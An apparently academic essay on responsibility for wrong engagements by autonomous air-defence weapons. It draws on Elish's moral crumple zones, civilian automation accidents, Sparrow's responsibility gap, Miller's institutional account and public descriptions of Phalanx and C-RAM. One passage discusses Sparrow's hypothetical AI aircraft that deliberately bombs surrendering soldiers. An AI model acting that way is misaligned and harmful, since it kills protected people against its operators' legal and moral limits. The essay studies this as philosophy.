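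For Schmitt and Thurnher, the reasonableness of using a weapon depends partly on how long ago a human last set its parameters. As time passes, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. In their example, a weapon is programmed from a study of people's daily movements around a target, and the programming goes out of date as habits change. A commander who knows that jamming will cut the link, or that the weapon will be under water, should assume that launch is her last chance to exercise judgment. She can then choose a shorter mission or a smaller area.

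The captain is aboard the ship and can turn the mode off whenever she likes, which most minelayers cannot do with their mines. Her duty therefore continues after activation, so she must keep track of what has changed and switch the mode off when the reasons for using it no longer hold. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the American delegation to the Geneva talks proposed precautions along these lines, including warnings to civil air traffic, monitoring the weapon while it operates, and self-destruct mechanisms. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes advance control directives, a method for settling a human's responsibility before deployment. The captain's directive might require automatic fire to end at once if a ceasefire begins or an airliner leaves the route, whoever is at the console.

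The continuing duty answers the objection, but it also changes the view. If the captain can be at fault for not switching the mode off at three o'clock, then switching it on at noon was not the last human decision. Her responsibility depends partly on what she could have noticed and how quickly she could have acted, which are the same questions an inquiry has to ask about a supervisor.

### Test results and orders from above

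The captain might also say that she relied on other people. Engineers tested the system, officials approved it, and her admiral told her to use it.

The captain is entitled to rely on tests up to a point. The US Department of Defense requires a weapon to have demonstrated appropriate performance under realistic conditions, and no captain can repeat that work at sea. If the engineers concealed a defect, the fault is theirs. The US government's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) adds that it may be appropriate for designers to consider ways of making civilian casualties less likely, so some of the duty begins with them. But testers cannot know which air route the ship will be near, and Schmitt and Thurnher explain that legal reviewers of a new weapon consider its intended use and generally not whether a particular attack would be proportionate. The captain therefore has to judge whether the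 weapon suits the place where she uses it.

A good test result can also mislead someone who uses the mode often. Suppose the system mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a missile in tests, and the same rate holds near the route. If 36 airliners pass in six hours, the chance that the system will fire at one of them is about one in 280. If the captain uses the mode for six hours every day for a month, the chance rises to roughly one in ten. She may have judged the risk correctly each day without considering the total. If the admiral ordered the month of use, the admiral was responsible for considering the total risk.

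The more an order settles, the more responsibility it shifts to whoever gave it. If the admiral fixed the place and the six hours, the admiral is the activator for those two choices and should answer for them. The captain still answers for whatever the order left to her, perhaps the criteria, the briefing and the choice of supervisor. The order doesn't fully excuse her, since Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a commander's decision does not relieve others of their own duties, and that soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An order for six hours of automatic defence near an air route would seldom be manifestly unlawful. When it isn't, the most the law seems to require is that she tell the admiral about the airliners and do what she can to protect them within the order.

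### Where this leaves the supervisor

The main defenders of this view hold the activator responsible for the shot without denying that the supervisor is responsible too. Schieman argues that people share responsibility in war, and Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command to settle who answers for an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires appropriate care from people who authorize a weapon's use, direct it or operate the weapon.

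The captain and the supervisor can therefore both answer for the airliner, the captain for exposing it to automatic fire on those terms and the supervisor for not using his veto if he had a real chance to. Blaming one need not reduce the blame on the other, just as Green's guilt did not excuse his superiors. Suppose the captain had ignored the storm forecast. If the supervisor recognized the airliner 40 seconds before the shot and did nothing, both were at fault, but if he had only two seconds, the fault was hers alone. If she had arranged everything well and he was asleep, the fault would be mainly his.

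However, the captain may count on the supervisor when she makes her own choices. She might accept the broader criteria, which an airliner with a dead transponder can meet, because she expects him to catch the mistake. That is reasonable only if he can catch it. So before noon she should have worked out how long he would have to act once an airliner turned off the route. At those distances it could be as little as a minute, less the time he needed to notice the turn and understand it.

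## The view that supervisors take blame for what they cannot stop

The captain who switched on the automatic mode was relying on a supervisor who might have had less than a minute to recognize an airliner. If that was too little time, the captain is at fault, not the supervisor. The third view is that people will probably blame the supervisor for a wrong engagement anyway, and that they shouldn't.

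*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) states this view most fully. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash and absorbs the impact to protect the driver. An operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology rather than a human, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". A person can end up in this role by accident or by design.

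The idea grew out of research on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the humans' work. The abstract of a 2016 conference draft, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, also lists automated warfare among her cases. Her 2019 article has no military case, so anyone who applies the term "moral crumple zone" to weapons has to make that part of the argument themselves.

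### Three civilian accidents

On 28 March 1979 workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. Other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, kept backup water from getting in, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

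Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the managers had put up with the clogged pipe for weeks, and the designers had built a control room that hid what the operators needed to know. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish observes that when people speak of human error, they generally mean the operator's, not the designer's.

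Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling it. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to push the nose down. But the aircraft's angle to the airflow had become so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

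French investigators listed the cockpit's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish traces the focus on the pilots partly to regulation. An American rule, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, even though software now does most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned in any way that certification recognizes, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

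On her account, engineers transfer control to the machine bit by bit, but the law and the public still treat the pilot as the one flying the aircraft. The machine hands back control when conditions are worst, to people whose skills have faded over long hours of monitoring, and who are then judged as if they had been flying all along.

The third accident most resembles one involving an on-the-loop weapon. On 18 March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch and take over if something went wrong. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator. Elish pointed out that the software had failed to recognize a pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled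 Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

She had only a preliminary report to work from. The final one, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, complicates her example. It found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, on a lit road with a clear view, and the driver had until about two seconds before the impact to brake fully. Vasquez looked up about one second before it. She had a television programme streaming on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, although her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

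So in the case closest to an on-the-loop weapon, the human could have stopped the harm, but Uber made her failure more likely. Five months earlier it had begun sending out one operator per car instead of two, and its supervisors rarely looked at the footage from the cameras pointed at the operators. The software was also designed to delay hard braking for a second after it detected a hazard, partly so that the operator could take control. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that operators are less likely to notice failures in more reliable systems. These findings don't excuse a driver who watches a video, but they show that Uber relied on its operators for a task that people are known to do badly.

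Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, and patients sued the manufacturer. She infers from the contrast that moral crumple zones are most likely when an accident becomes public immediately, before anyone has investigated, and when the operator could see that something was wrong. Both conditions would hold for many air-defence errors, because the loss of an airliner is news within hours and the supervisor has a screen. If she is right, a supervisor whose screen showed one ambiguous sign for two seconds is more likely to be blamed than one whose screen showed nothing.

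### The argument about weapons

Applied to on-the-loop weapons, the view comes to this:

1. The supervisor has the formal power to stop an engagement.
2. In most wrong engagements he has too little time or information to use it.
3. Inquiries and the public treat the formal power as real power.
4. People blame whoever they think could have stopped a harm and did not.
5. Blame therefore settles on the supervisor, including for engagements he could not have stopped.

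An on-the-loop weapon gives its supervisor a veto by definition, since a weapon without one would be out-of-the-loop. Whether the supervisor can use that veto depends on the time available and what the screen shows, and may vary from weapon to weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers a hypothetical weapon whose operator has very little time to veto, and asks under what conditions she could actually do so. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less human control* (2021), drawing on a study of air-defence systems, describes operators whose roles are "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex" and who lack the time or the understanding to think decisions through.

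Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports a view among NATO air-power thinkers that as events speed up, humans move from approving engagements to holding a veto over them. If so, militaries rely on the veto mostly where time is shortest, which is also a general reason to expect it to be hard to use. A supervisor has to look at every track to find the rare mistake he must stop, so he may have no less to do than an approver. Even when he finds it, he may defer to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it.

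The claim that people mistake formal power for real power is also empirical, and the civilian accidents are only weak evidence for it. Elish selected them because they show the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. The Uber investigators didn't make this mistake, since they calculated how long the operator had to react. Inquiries into military errors and experiments on blame can test the claim more directly.

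Calling the result unfair also assumes that people should be blamed only if they had a fair chance to do better. Measurement cannot settle whether that is true, though most people accept it in other settings.

The claim that blame concentrates on the supervisor is stronger than the claim that he attracts some of it, since the captain could attract more. An article in The Jerusalem Post suggests that this concentration could happen by elimination. Commanders can say they could not have foreseen the error, engineers finished their work long ago, and states rarely volunteer to take legal responsibility, which leaves the soldier at the end of the chain. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, want humans to remain both a "fail-safe actor", who can prevent a failure, and an "accountability attractor", who can answer for it. Without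 a usable veto, a supervisor is only an accountability attractor.

### What is peculiar to the supervisor's position

People often forgive omissions more easily than acts, but a supervisor's job is to step in, so his inaction looks like neglect of the whole job. At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. A prosecutor could say the same of almost any supervisor, and it would sound equally damning whether he had been asleep for an hour or had only two seconds to react.

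The supervisor is also under pressure not to veto. Suppose the captain's ship is under attack, and 99 of every 100 objects that meet the system's criteria are missiles. The supervisor notices that an object is turning slowly, which is ten times as common among airliners as among missiles. The chance that it is an airliner rises from one in a hundred to about one in eleven. If he vetoes in such cases, he will be wrong roughly ten times out of eleven, and any of those mistakes could lose the ship. Letting the system fire may well be the reasonable choice, but about once in eleven times it will destroy an airliner. An inquiry will be held only in that case, after everyone knows what the object was.

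The console's log may show when the track appeared, that the veto was working and that nobody used it, but it can't show what the supervisor had understood or which of six other tracks he was looking at. By itself, the log makes his inaction look like a decision. The Uber car's cabin camera had a similar effect. American television repeatedly showed its footage of the operator's lowered eyes, and press attention soon turned to her as the cause of the crash.

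### Objections

One objection is that the supervisor may have accepted the role knowingly, since soldiers train for the console, know that the system can make mistakes, and sometimes volunteer. This objection has force where the supervisor broke a rule he could have kept, for example by watching a video. It has much less force where he kept every rule and ran out of time, because he didn't agree to do the impossible. He may not have known how little time he would have, and a soldier who does know can't always turn down the post. A warning doesn't change this. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presenting the company's Autosteer software in 2015 as almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel while insisting that they were still responsible. A manual that holds the supervisor answerable for every engagement would protect a weapon's designers in the same way.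 MIT Technology Review reports Elish's suggestion that regulators of self-driving cars consider whether the role safety drivers have to play is reasonable. The same question is worth asking about a supervisor's role before a military fields a weapon.

Supervisors do catch errors, but the argument requires only that the veto be unusable in most of the engagements that go wrong. If supervisors stop the slow and obvious mistakes, the ones that get through will tend to be fast or confusing. Supervisors' successes can then count against them, since a commander who has seen three good vetoes will expect a fourth. Still, an inquiry cannot assume that a supervisor was powerless. It has to measure the veto window for each engagement, as the NTSB in effect did for the car.

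Militaries may also protect their operators from blame, because they need people to staff these consoles and because officers who know how hard the work is may be slow to punish them. But some ranks may be better protected than others. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an article on civilian harm and military teams of humans and AI, cites the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Personnel were punished, but nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack. A human crew fired the weapons, so the case shows that blame can stop at a low rank, but not that automation causes this.

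That points to another objection. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap AI creates comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. The Therac-25 case, where the manufacturer was blamed, is consistent with that. If so, supervisors of on-the-loop weapons don't have to end up with the blame. A military could prevent it, for instance by recording before activation how much time it expects the supervisor to have. But if it doesn't, the person at the console remains the easiest to blame.

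### Headlines, careers and courts

Blame can mean public criticism, career damage or punishment, and the argument is not equally strong for all three. Public criticism comes first and needs no proof. A superior who loses confidence in a supervisor can take him off the console and pass him over for promotion, perhaps without a hearing. Punishment usually follows a hearing, where a lawyer can show how short the veto window was. A powerless supervisor is therefore probably most exposed to public criticism and best protected against punishment.

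Civilian cases show how much news coverage and formal blame can differ. Coverage of Flight 447 focused on the pilots, who died in the crash. On 21 May 2026, almost 17 years later, a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court thought that the companies could have prevented the disaster by dealing sooner with sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. Each received the maximum fine, €225,000. The conviction reversed a 2023 acquittal and is not final, since Airbus announced a further appeal in *AF447 Flight* (2026).

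In Arizona, the formal blame stayed with the operator. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car "it was not a question of if but when". Vasquez was able to intervene, so she was not punished for something she could not have stopped, but she was the only one punished among the parties whose failures the investigators had identified.

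Public and formal blame can also reinforce each other. Elish's argument covers how people perceive blame, mainly in America, and not theories of legal liability. But she suspects that these perceptions end up in official reports, and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits over the accidents it investigates. It still found that the "probable cause" of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and LAist cited that failure as the main cause in its story about her guilty plea.

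## The view that no individual can fairly be blamed when no human intervenes

A supervisor who had two seconds to act may be blamed unfairly, but an out-of-the-loop weapon has no supervisor. The remaining candidates for blame are the people who built the weapon, the activator who launched it, and the weapon itself. On this view, it would sometimes be unfair to blame any of them. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for the harm but nobody can fairly be blamed.

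*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term for machines in general. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this breaks down when machines learn, for example through neural networks, because makers and operators can no longer predict, even in principle, how the machines will behave. Society would then have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. Three years later the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons, without citing Matthias. Unlike Matthias, he favoured giving up the machines, and concluded that no military should use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the people they kill.

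### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine knew they wanted to surrender and killed them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the sight of the killing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

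His argument rests on the condition that a military fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies like vermin and leaves the relatives of the dead with no answer about who decided on the killing and why. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident. His condition rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

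The *programmer* is at fault if the aircraft bombed the column because of careless design. But if the manufacturer warned buyers that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

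The *commander* accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, as an artillery officer does when firing shells that may land off target. He thinks this comparison works only while the weapon is merely unreliable. If it really chooses its own targets, her orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point she would be taking the blame for decisions she did not control.

Blaming the *machine* makes sense only if someone could punish it. For Sparrow, punishment requires that the machine suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He expects no weapon in the foreseeable future to meet that standard. One that did would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the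 debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Oimann (2023) reports a contrary proposal by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who would sanction machines by restricting them or rewriting their code. That might make the weapon safer, but it seems closer to a repair than a punishment.

Once all three are ruled out, a military must either blame the commander anyway, which is unfair to her, or blame nobody, which is unfair to the dead. Sparrow sees the same difficulty with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

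### Whether the argument reaches air defence

Sparrow's argument concerns a machine that acts on reasons that depend on its own internal states, which work like beliefs, desires and values. The machine can revise those states, learn from experience and choose its own targets. Sparrow sets aside "fire and forget" weapons, which he thinks raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons, and he regards the autonomous weapons of 2007 as still comparable to them.

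The airfield battery is on the simple side of that line because it applies criteria that people wrote and can't form new ones. He also excludes its type of error from his example. The battery's computer mistook a fighter for a missile, whereas the imaginary aircraft recognized surrendering soldiers and bombed them anyway. So even if the battery ran with nobody at the console, his argument would leave the person who activated it responsible for the shot, much as an artillery officer is.

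A battery that used a neural network to classify tracks would be a harder case. It would have learned patterns that nobody wrote down, and its engineers might be unable to explain why it mistook a particular fighter for a missile. This resembles Matthias's problem, which concerns prediction. It is less clearly Sparrow's problem, because the battery would still pursue a goal that people gave it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, conjecture that the important difference is whether a system can choose its own ends.

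Predictability is also a matter of degree. Engineers who cannot foresee a particular error may still know from tests how often errors happen, and Miller (2025) points out that a weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot keep learning during a mission. An activator who knows the error rate and switches the battery on accepts a known risk, even if nobody can explain the network's mistake.

Sparrow suggests that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. But the pilot's position differs from that of the commander of Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. If the pilot had other evidence and time to check it, an inquiry can ask why she accepted the label. If she had neither, it can ask who sent her to fight with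 only that label.

### Bad intent and carelessness

Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon to commit a crime. For example, an engineer programs it to attack civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack. That person is responsible, however autonomous the weapon is. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. If there is a responsibility gap, it is in the hard cases.

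Simpson and Müller think that Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers counts against him, because it treats a case of negligence as a hard one. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller see no responsibility gap there, because its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants armed the children and led them into attacks in which unjust killings were likely. It is negligent to entrust a deadly task to anyone who lacks the competence for it, much as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. They accept that gaps exist elsewhere, as when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993. Unlike Kony, the boys' parents had not armed them and sent them to kill. Simpson and Müller presume that the parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, so nobody was fully responsible for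 it.

This is a good reply to the example of the surrendering soldiers. A commander who sends out an aircraft that might kill prisoners in revenge is at least negligent, whatever the aircraft's inner life is like. The reply is weaker for a weapon that has passed demanding tests and has a good record, because it may be reasonable to entrust the task to it. When such a weapon makes a rare error, a critic who calls the commander negligent assumes what they need to show.

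### Shared blame

Some philosophers reply that there is always somebody to hold responsible. Oimann cites Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who would hold responsible anyone who risked the harm or made even a minimal causal contribution to it. She objects that such replies miss the point, because the gap in the narrow sense concerns whether the people who *used* the weapon deserve blame for what it did. A manufacturer's duty to build a safe weapon does not replace the user's duties.

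She also distinguishes the gap from the "problem of many hands", in which an organization causes harm but it seems unfair to hold any individual member responsible. The group is still responsible in that case. Tracing everyone's contribution doesn't settle who deserves blame. If 20 people each did their part with reasonable care, dividing the outcome among them doesn't make any of them careless. Sharing responsibility doesn't reduce anyone's fault either, because, as Oimann points out, there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

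The philosopher Sven Nyholm would treat the weapon as a junior partner in a team that humans lead. He compares it to a child who gardens at a parent's request while the parent watches. The comparison suits an on-the-loop weapon whose supervisor has plenty of time to intervene, but it suits an out-of-the-loop weapon badly, because the parent can stop the child from pulling up the wrong plant and no one can stop the weapon. Oimann worries that if responsibility simply passes up a hierarchy, a commander may be blamed because of her rank rather than anything she did.

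### Accidents without a culprit

Other writers accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this is a new problem. Patrick Taylor Smith, whose work Oimann surveys, observes that human soldiers also regularly cause deaths that nobody answers for. Simpson and Müller also explain when such deaths are acceptable.

They start with a bridge that its engineers had to make strong enough for vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is at fault. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault, because the resources needed to make it withstand such rain would have been better spent elsewhere. They call the degree of reliability a system ought to have its tolerance level.

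They then apply the idea to weapons. Public authorities would have to regulate how reliably an autonomous weapon spares noncombatants, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it within set limits. If everyone did so and the weapon still killed a civilian, the death would be a tragedy and would transgress the victim's rights, but nobody would be to blame.

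Sparrow can accept some deaths like that, because his condition excludes only weapons whose killings *typically* leave nobody to blame. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many wrong engagements have an ordinary human cause, such as a badly chosen place or careless target criteria. If most do, the gap covers only the rest. The share with such a cause is unknown for weapons that nobody has built yet.

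Simpson and Müller's standard is also stricter than the bridge suggests. The weapon must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as the technology allows. They think reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. In an example they borrow, 20 million people each face the same small risk, and 40 are expected to die. A policy that cuts expected deaths to 11 by putting one million of those people at greater risk is objectionable, even when the alternative is to lower everyone's risk equally and expect 20 deaths.

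The captain who used automatic fire near an air route may have done something similar. Her crew became safer, but the passengers flying past may have faced a greater risk than if a human had approved each shot. If so, the airliner's loss was not a blameless accident by this standard, however reliable the system was. The case of the allied pilot near the airfield is less clear. The automatic mode endangered him too, but he may have benefited because it also protected the runway he was about to land on.

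### Miller's institutional answer

Miller thinks that institutions can close at least some gaps in responsibility by deciding in advance who will answer for what. He first argues that leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible when it causes unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

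Miller calls this collective responsibility, by which he means responsibility that individuals hold jointly. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm the report from drone video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. He adds that there could be grounds for holding the whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier penalties for commanders than for their subordinates.

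Institutions can also create new responsibilities. A military could, for instance, require one officer to check the flight schedule before anyone switches a battery to automatic. If that officer skipped the check and the battery shot down a returning fighter, the officer could be blamed for neglecting that duty. But assigning people a duty cannot make them blameworthy for an error that they did everything reasonable to prevent.

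A military could also misuse this power to make a supervisor answer for every engagement, including those he had no time to judge. Miller guards against this by requiring roles and equipment that let people use their moral judgment responsibly. Giving a supervisor two seconds to veto an engagement would usually not meet that requirement.

Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons. He argues that machines cannot recognize innocence or act on a moral principle for its own sake, and can only follow physical stand-ins for moral rules, such as the color of a uniform or whether someone is carrying a weapon. He concludes that people who understand the principles must remain in control, which he thinks rules out weapons that nobody can override. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would leave out an override when they could include one. Sparrow had given a military reason in 2007. The communications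 link to a human overseer is a weak point that enemies will attack, so a weapon that needs no link can survive longer and operate farther away. This doesn't answer Miller's moral objection, but it suggests why some states would resist the prohibition.

Miller treats on-the-loop weapons differently because a human can shut them down or take over. He allows them in war, under certain conditions, when an in-the-loop weapon could not do the job. Who is responsible for a wrong engagement differs across the several situations he describes.

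| Situation | What the human can do | Who answers, on Miller's account |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough time and information to judge each target | Override any engagement | Those able to override it, jointly with the commanders who chose the weapon |
| Many aircraft attack a warship, with no civilians nearby | Stop the automatic process, but not judge each attacker | The operator, for failing to override it when required; the commanders, for using the weapon |
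| One attacker brings a massive bomb towards a city | Press the override, but without time for a reliable judgment | The commanders who decided to use the weapon |

In the bomb case, Miller holds the commanders responsible even though an operator could physically have pressed the override. Someone worried about moral crumple zones would welcome that. But it makes his prohibition harder to defend, because the operator has hardly more control over that shot than he would over an out-of-the-loop weapon. The permitted weapon differs from the prohibited one in having an override that nobody has time to use well.

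The warship raises a different difficulty, because the machine might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's, as Miller (2025) warns in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. Suppose the supervisor suspects that one of 30 approaching aircraft is friendly but cannot find it in time. If he stops the whole system, the ship loses the only defence that can cope with the attack. His duty is to override "as required", but if the procedures don't say when he should stop the system, an inquiry may decide afterwards that he should have stopped it.

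### Compensation from the state

A state can also be responsible for a wrong engagement when no individual deserves blame. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, a party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation if the case demands it. The party is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Those members usually include the person who activates a weapon, though not the weapon itself. The government therefore gains nothing under this article by showing that the supervisor ignored his orders, which removes one motive for blaming him.

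The article still applies only to violations. If the captain took every reasonable precaution and her system hit an airliner anyway, her state may not have violated the law and so may owe nothing under the article. The allied pilot's family would probably need another basis for a claim, because the law of armed conflict does little to protect soldiers from mistakes by their own side.

In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong that a court usually remedies with damages rather than punishment. Oimann groups the proposal with other arrangements for repairing harm regardless of moral fault. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about an antimalarial drug that causes hallucinations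 in a few patients. The company may owe those patients compensation without being to blame, provided the drug's overall value justifies selling it.

Oimann doubts that compensation can close the responsibility gap. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, which opens when people want to punish someone for a serious harm but no suitable candidate exists. Money can repair some of the damage without satisfying that wish. If she is right, a state that pays the airliner passengers' families hasn't removed the pressure to find a culprit, and that pressure may still fall on the supervisor who was at the screen.

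The Uber crash is at least consistent with this, since the company's settlement with the victim's family did not keep prosecutors from charging the operator. But the operator could have stopped the car, so the case doesn't show that people who can't intervene are still open to blame after a company pays.

Under another arrangement in Oimann's survey, someone gives informed consent beforehand to bear responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This is less unfair to an officer who was free to refuse, and it gives the victims' relatives someone to hold responsible. But they would know that the officer had only volunteered to take the blame and had done nothing wrong. It would also be hard to tell whether a junior officer in an army had really volunteered.

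Compensation could still ease the pressure on operators, depending on what a claimant has to prove. If the state had to pay whenever its weapon destroyed an airliner, the passengers' families could claim without examining the supervisor's conduct. Article 91 requires compensation only for violations of the law, so the families' lawyers have a reason to examine everything the supervisor did, and they will easily find that he did not use his veto.

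A government can also pay compensation, deny any wrongdoing and discipline the supervisor. The Paris court that convicted the companies over Flight 447 assigned the pilots none of the formal blame, but its decision came too late to spare their reputations. To protect a supervisor, a military would have to admit its own failures early, for example that it had given him too little time or set the battery's criteria badly.

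Miller's account could support such an admission, because it requires an inquiry to judge the commanders' decisions also. But people who act jointly are all responsible for the outcome, so the supervisor may share responsibility with the commanders, depending on whether he could have stopped the engagement.

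## Whether a supervisor has time and information to stop a wrong engagement

An inquiry judging a supervisor has to find out whether he could have stopped the engagement. That depends on how the system divides the work with its crew, how many seconds he had and what he knew. The systems discussed most often in this debate are the American Phalanx gun (with its land version, C-RAM), Aegis and Patriot, and Israel's Iron Dome.

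### Which settings wait for a human

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of automated functions in existing weapons, describes an in-the-loop and an on-the-loop mode for air-defence systems. In both, a commander decides whether to activate the system, oversees it and can stop it at any time. The rules for choosing between the modes seem to vary, and SIPRI found too little public information to compare them in detail.

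Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends warships against missiles that have got past every other defence. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) describes the whole sequence as automatic, from detecting a target to checking whether it is destroyed. According to SIPRI, the gun's computer tests whether an object is approaching, whether it would hit the ship on its present path, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the crew can adjust. These tests do not identify the object, and most close-in guns also lack a friend-or-foe check. A supervisor who sees only the data the computer uses therefore sees little more than a position, a course and a speed.

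SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire unless someone stops them, because they are the last line of defence. But in a 2014 parliamentary answer quoted by Drone Wars, Lord Astor of Hever said for the British government that with Phalanx, one such gun, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, wrote that in automatic mode the gun engages missiles without immediate human supervision. Both could be true if Astor meant the decision to switch the gun to automatic, or if British crews use a stricter setting than the gun allows. His answer doesn't make clear whether either is the case.

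The Block 1B version of the same gun keeps a human in the loop against small boats and helicopters. The crew must order it to fire, and it gives them an infrared view of the target. C-RAM, the land version, fires only at incoming projectiles, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. SIPRI treats C-RAM as a close-in weapon, which puts it among the systems that probably fire unless someone stops them.

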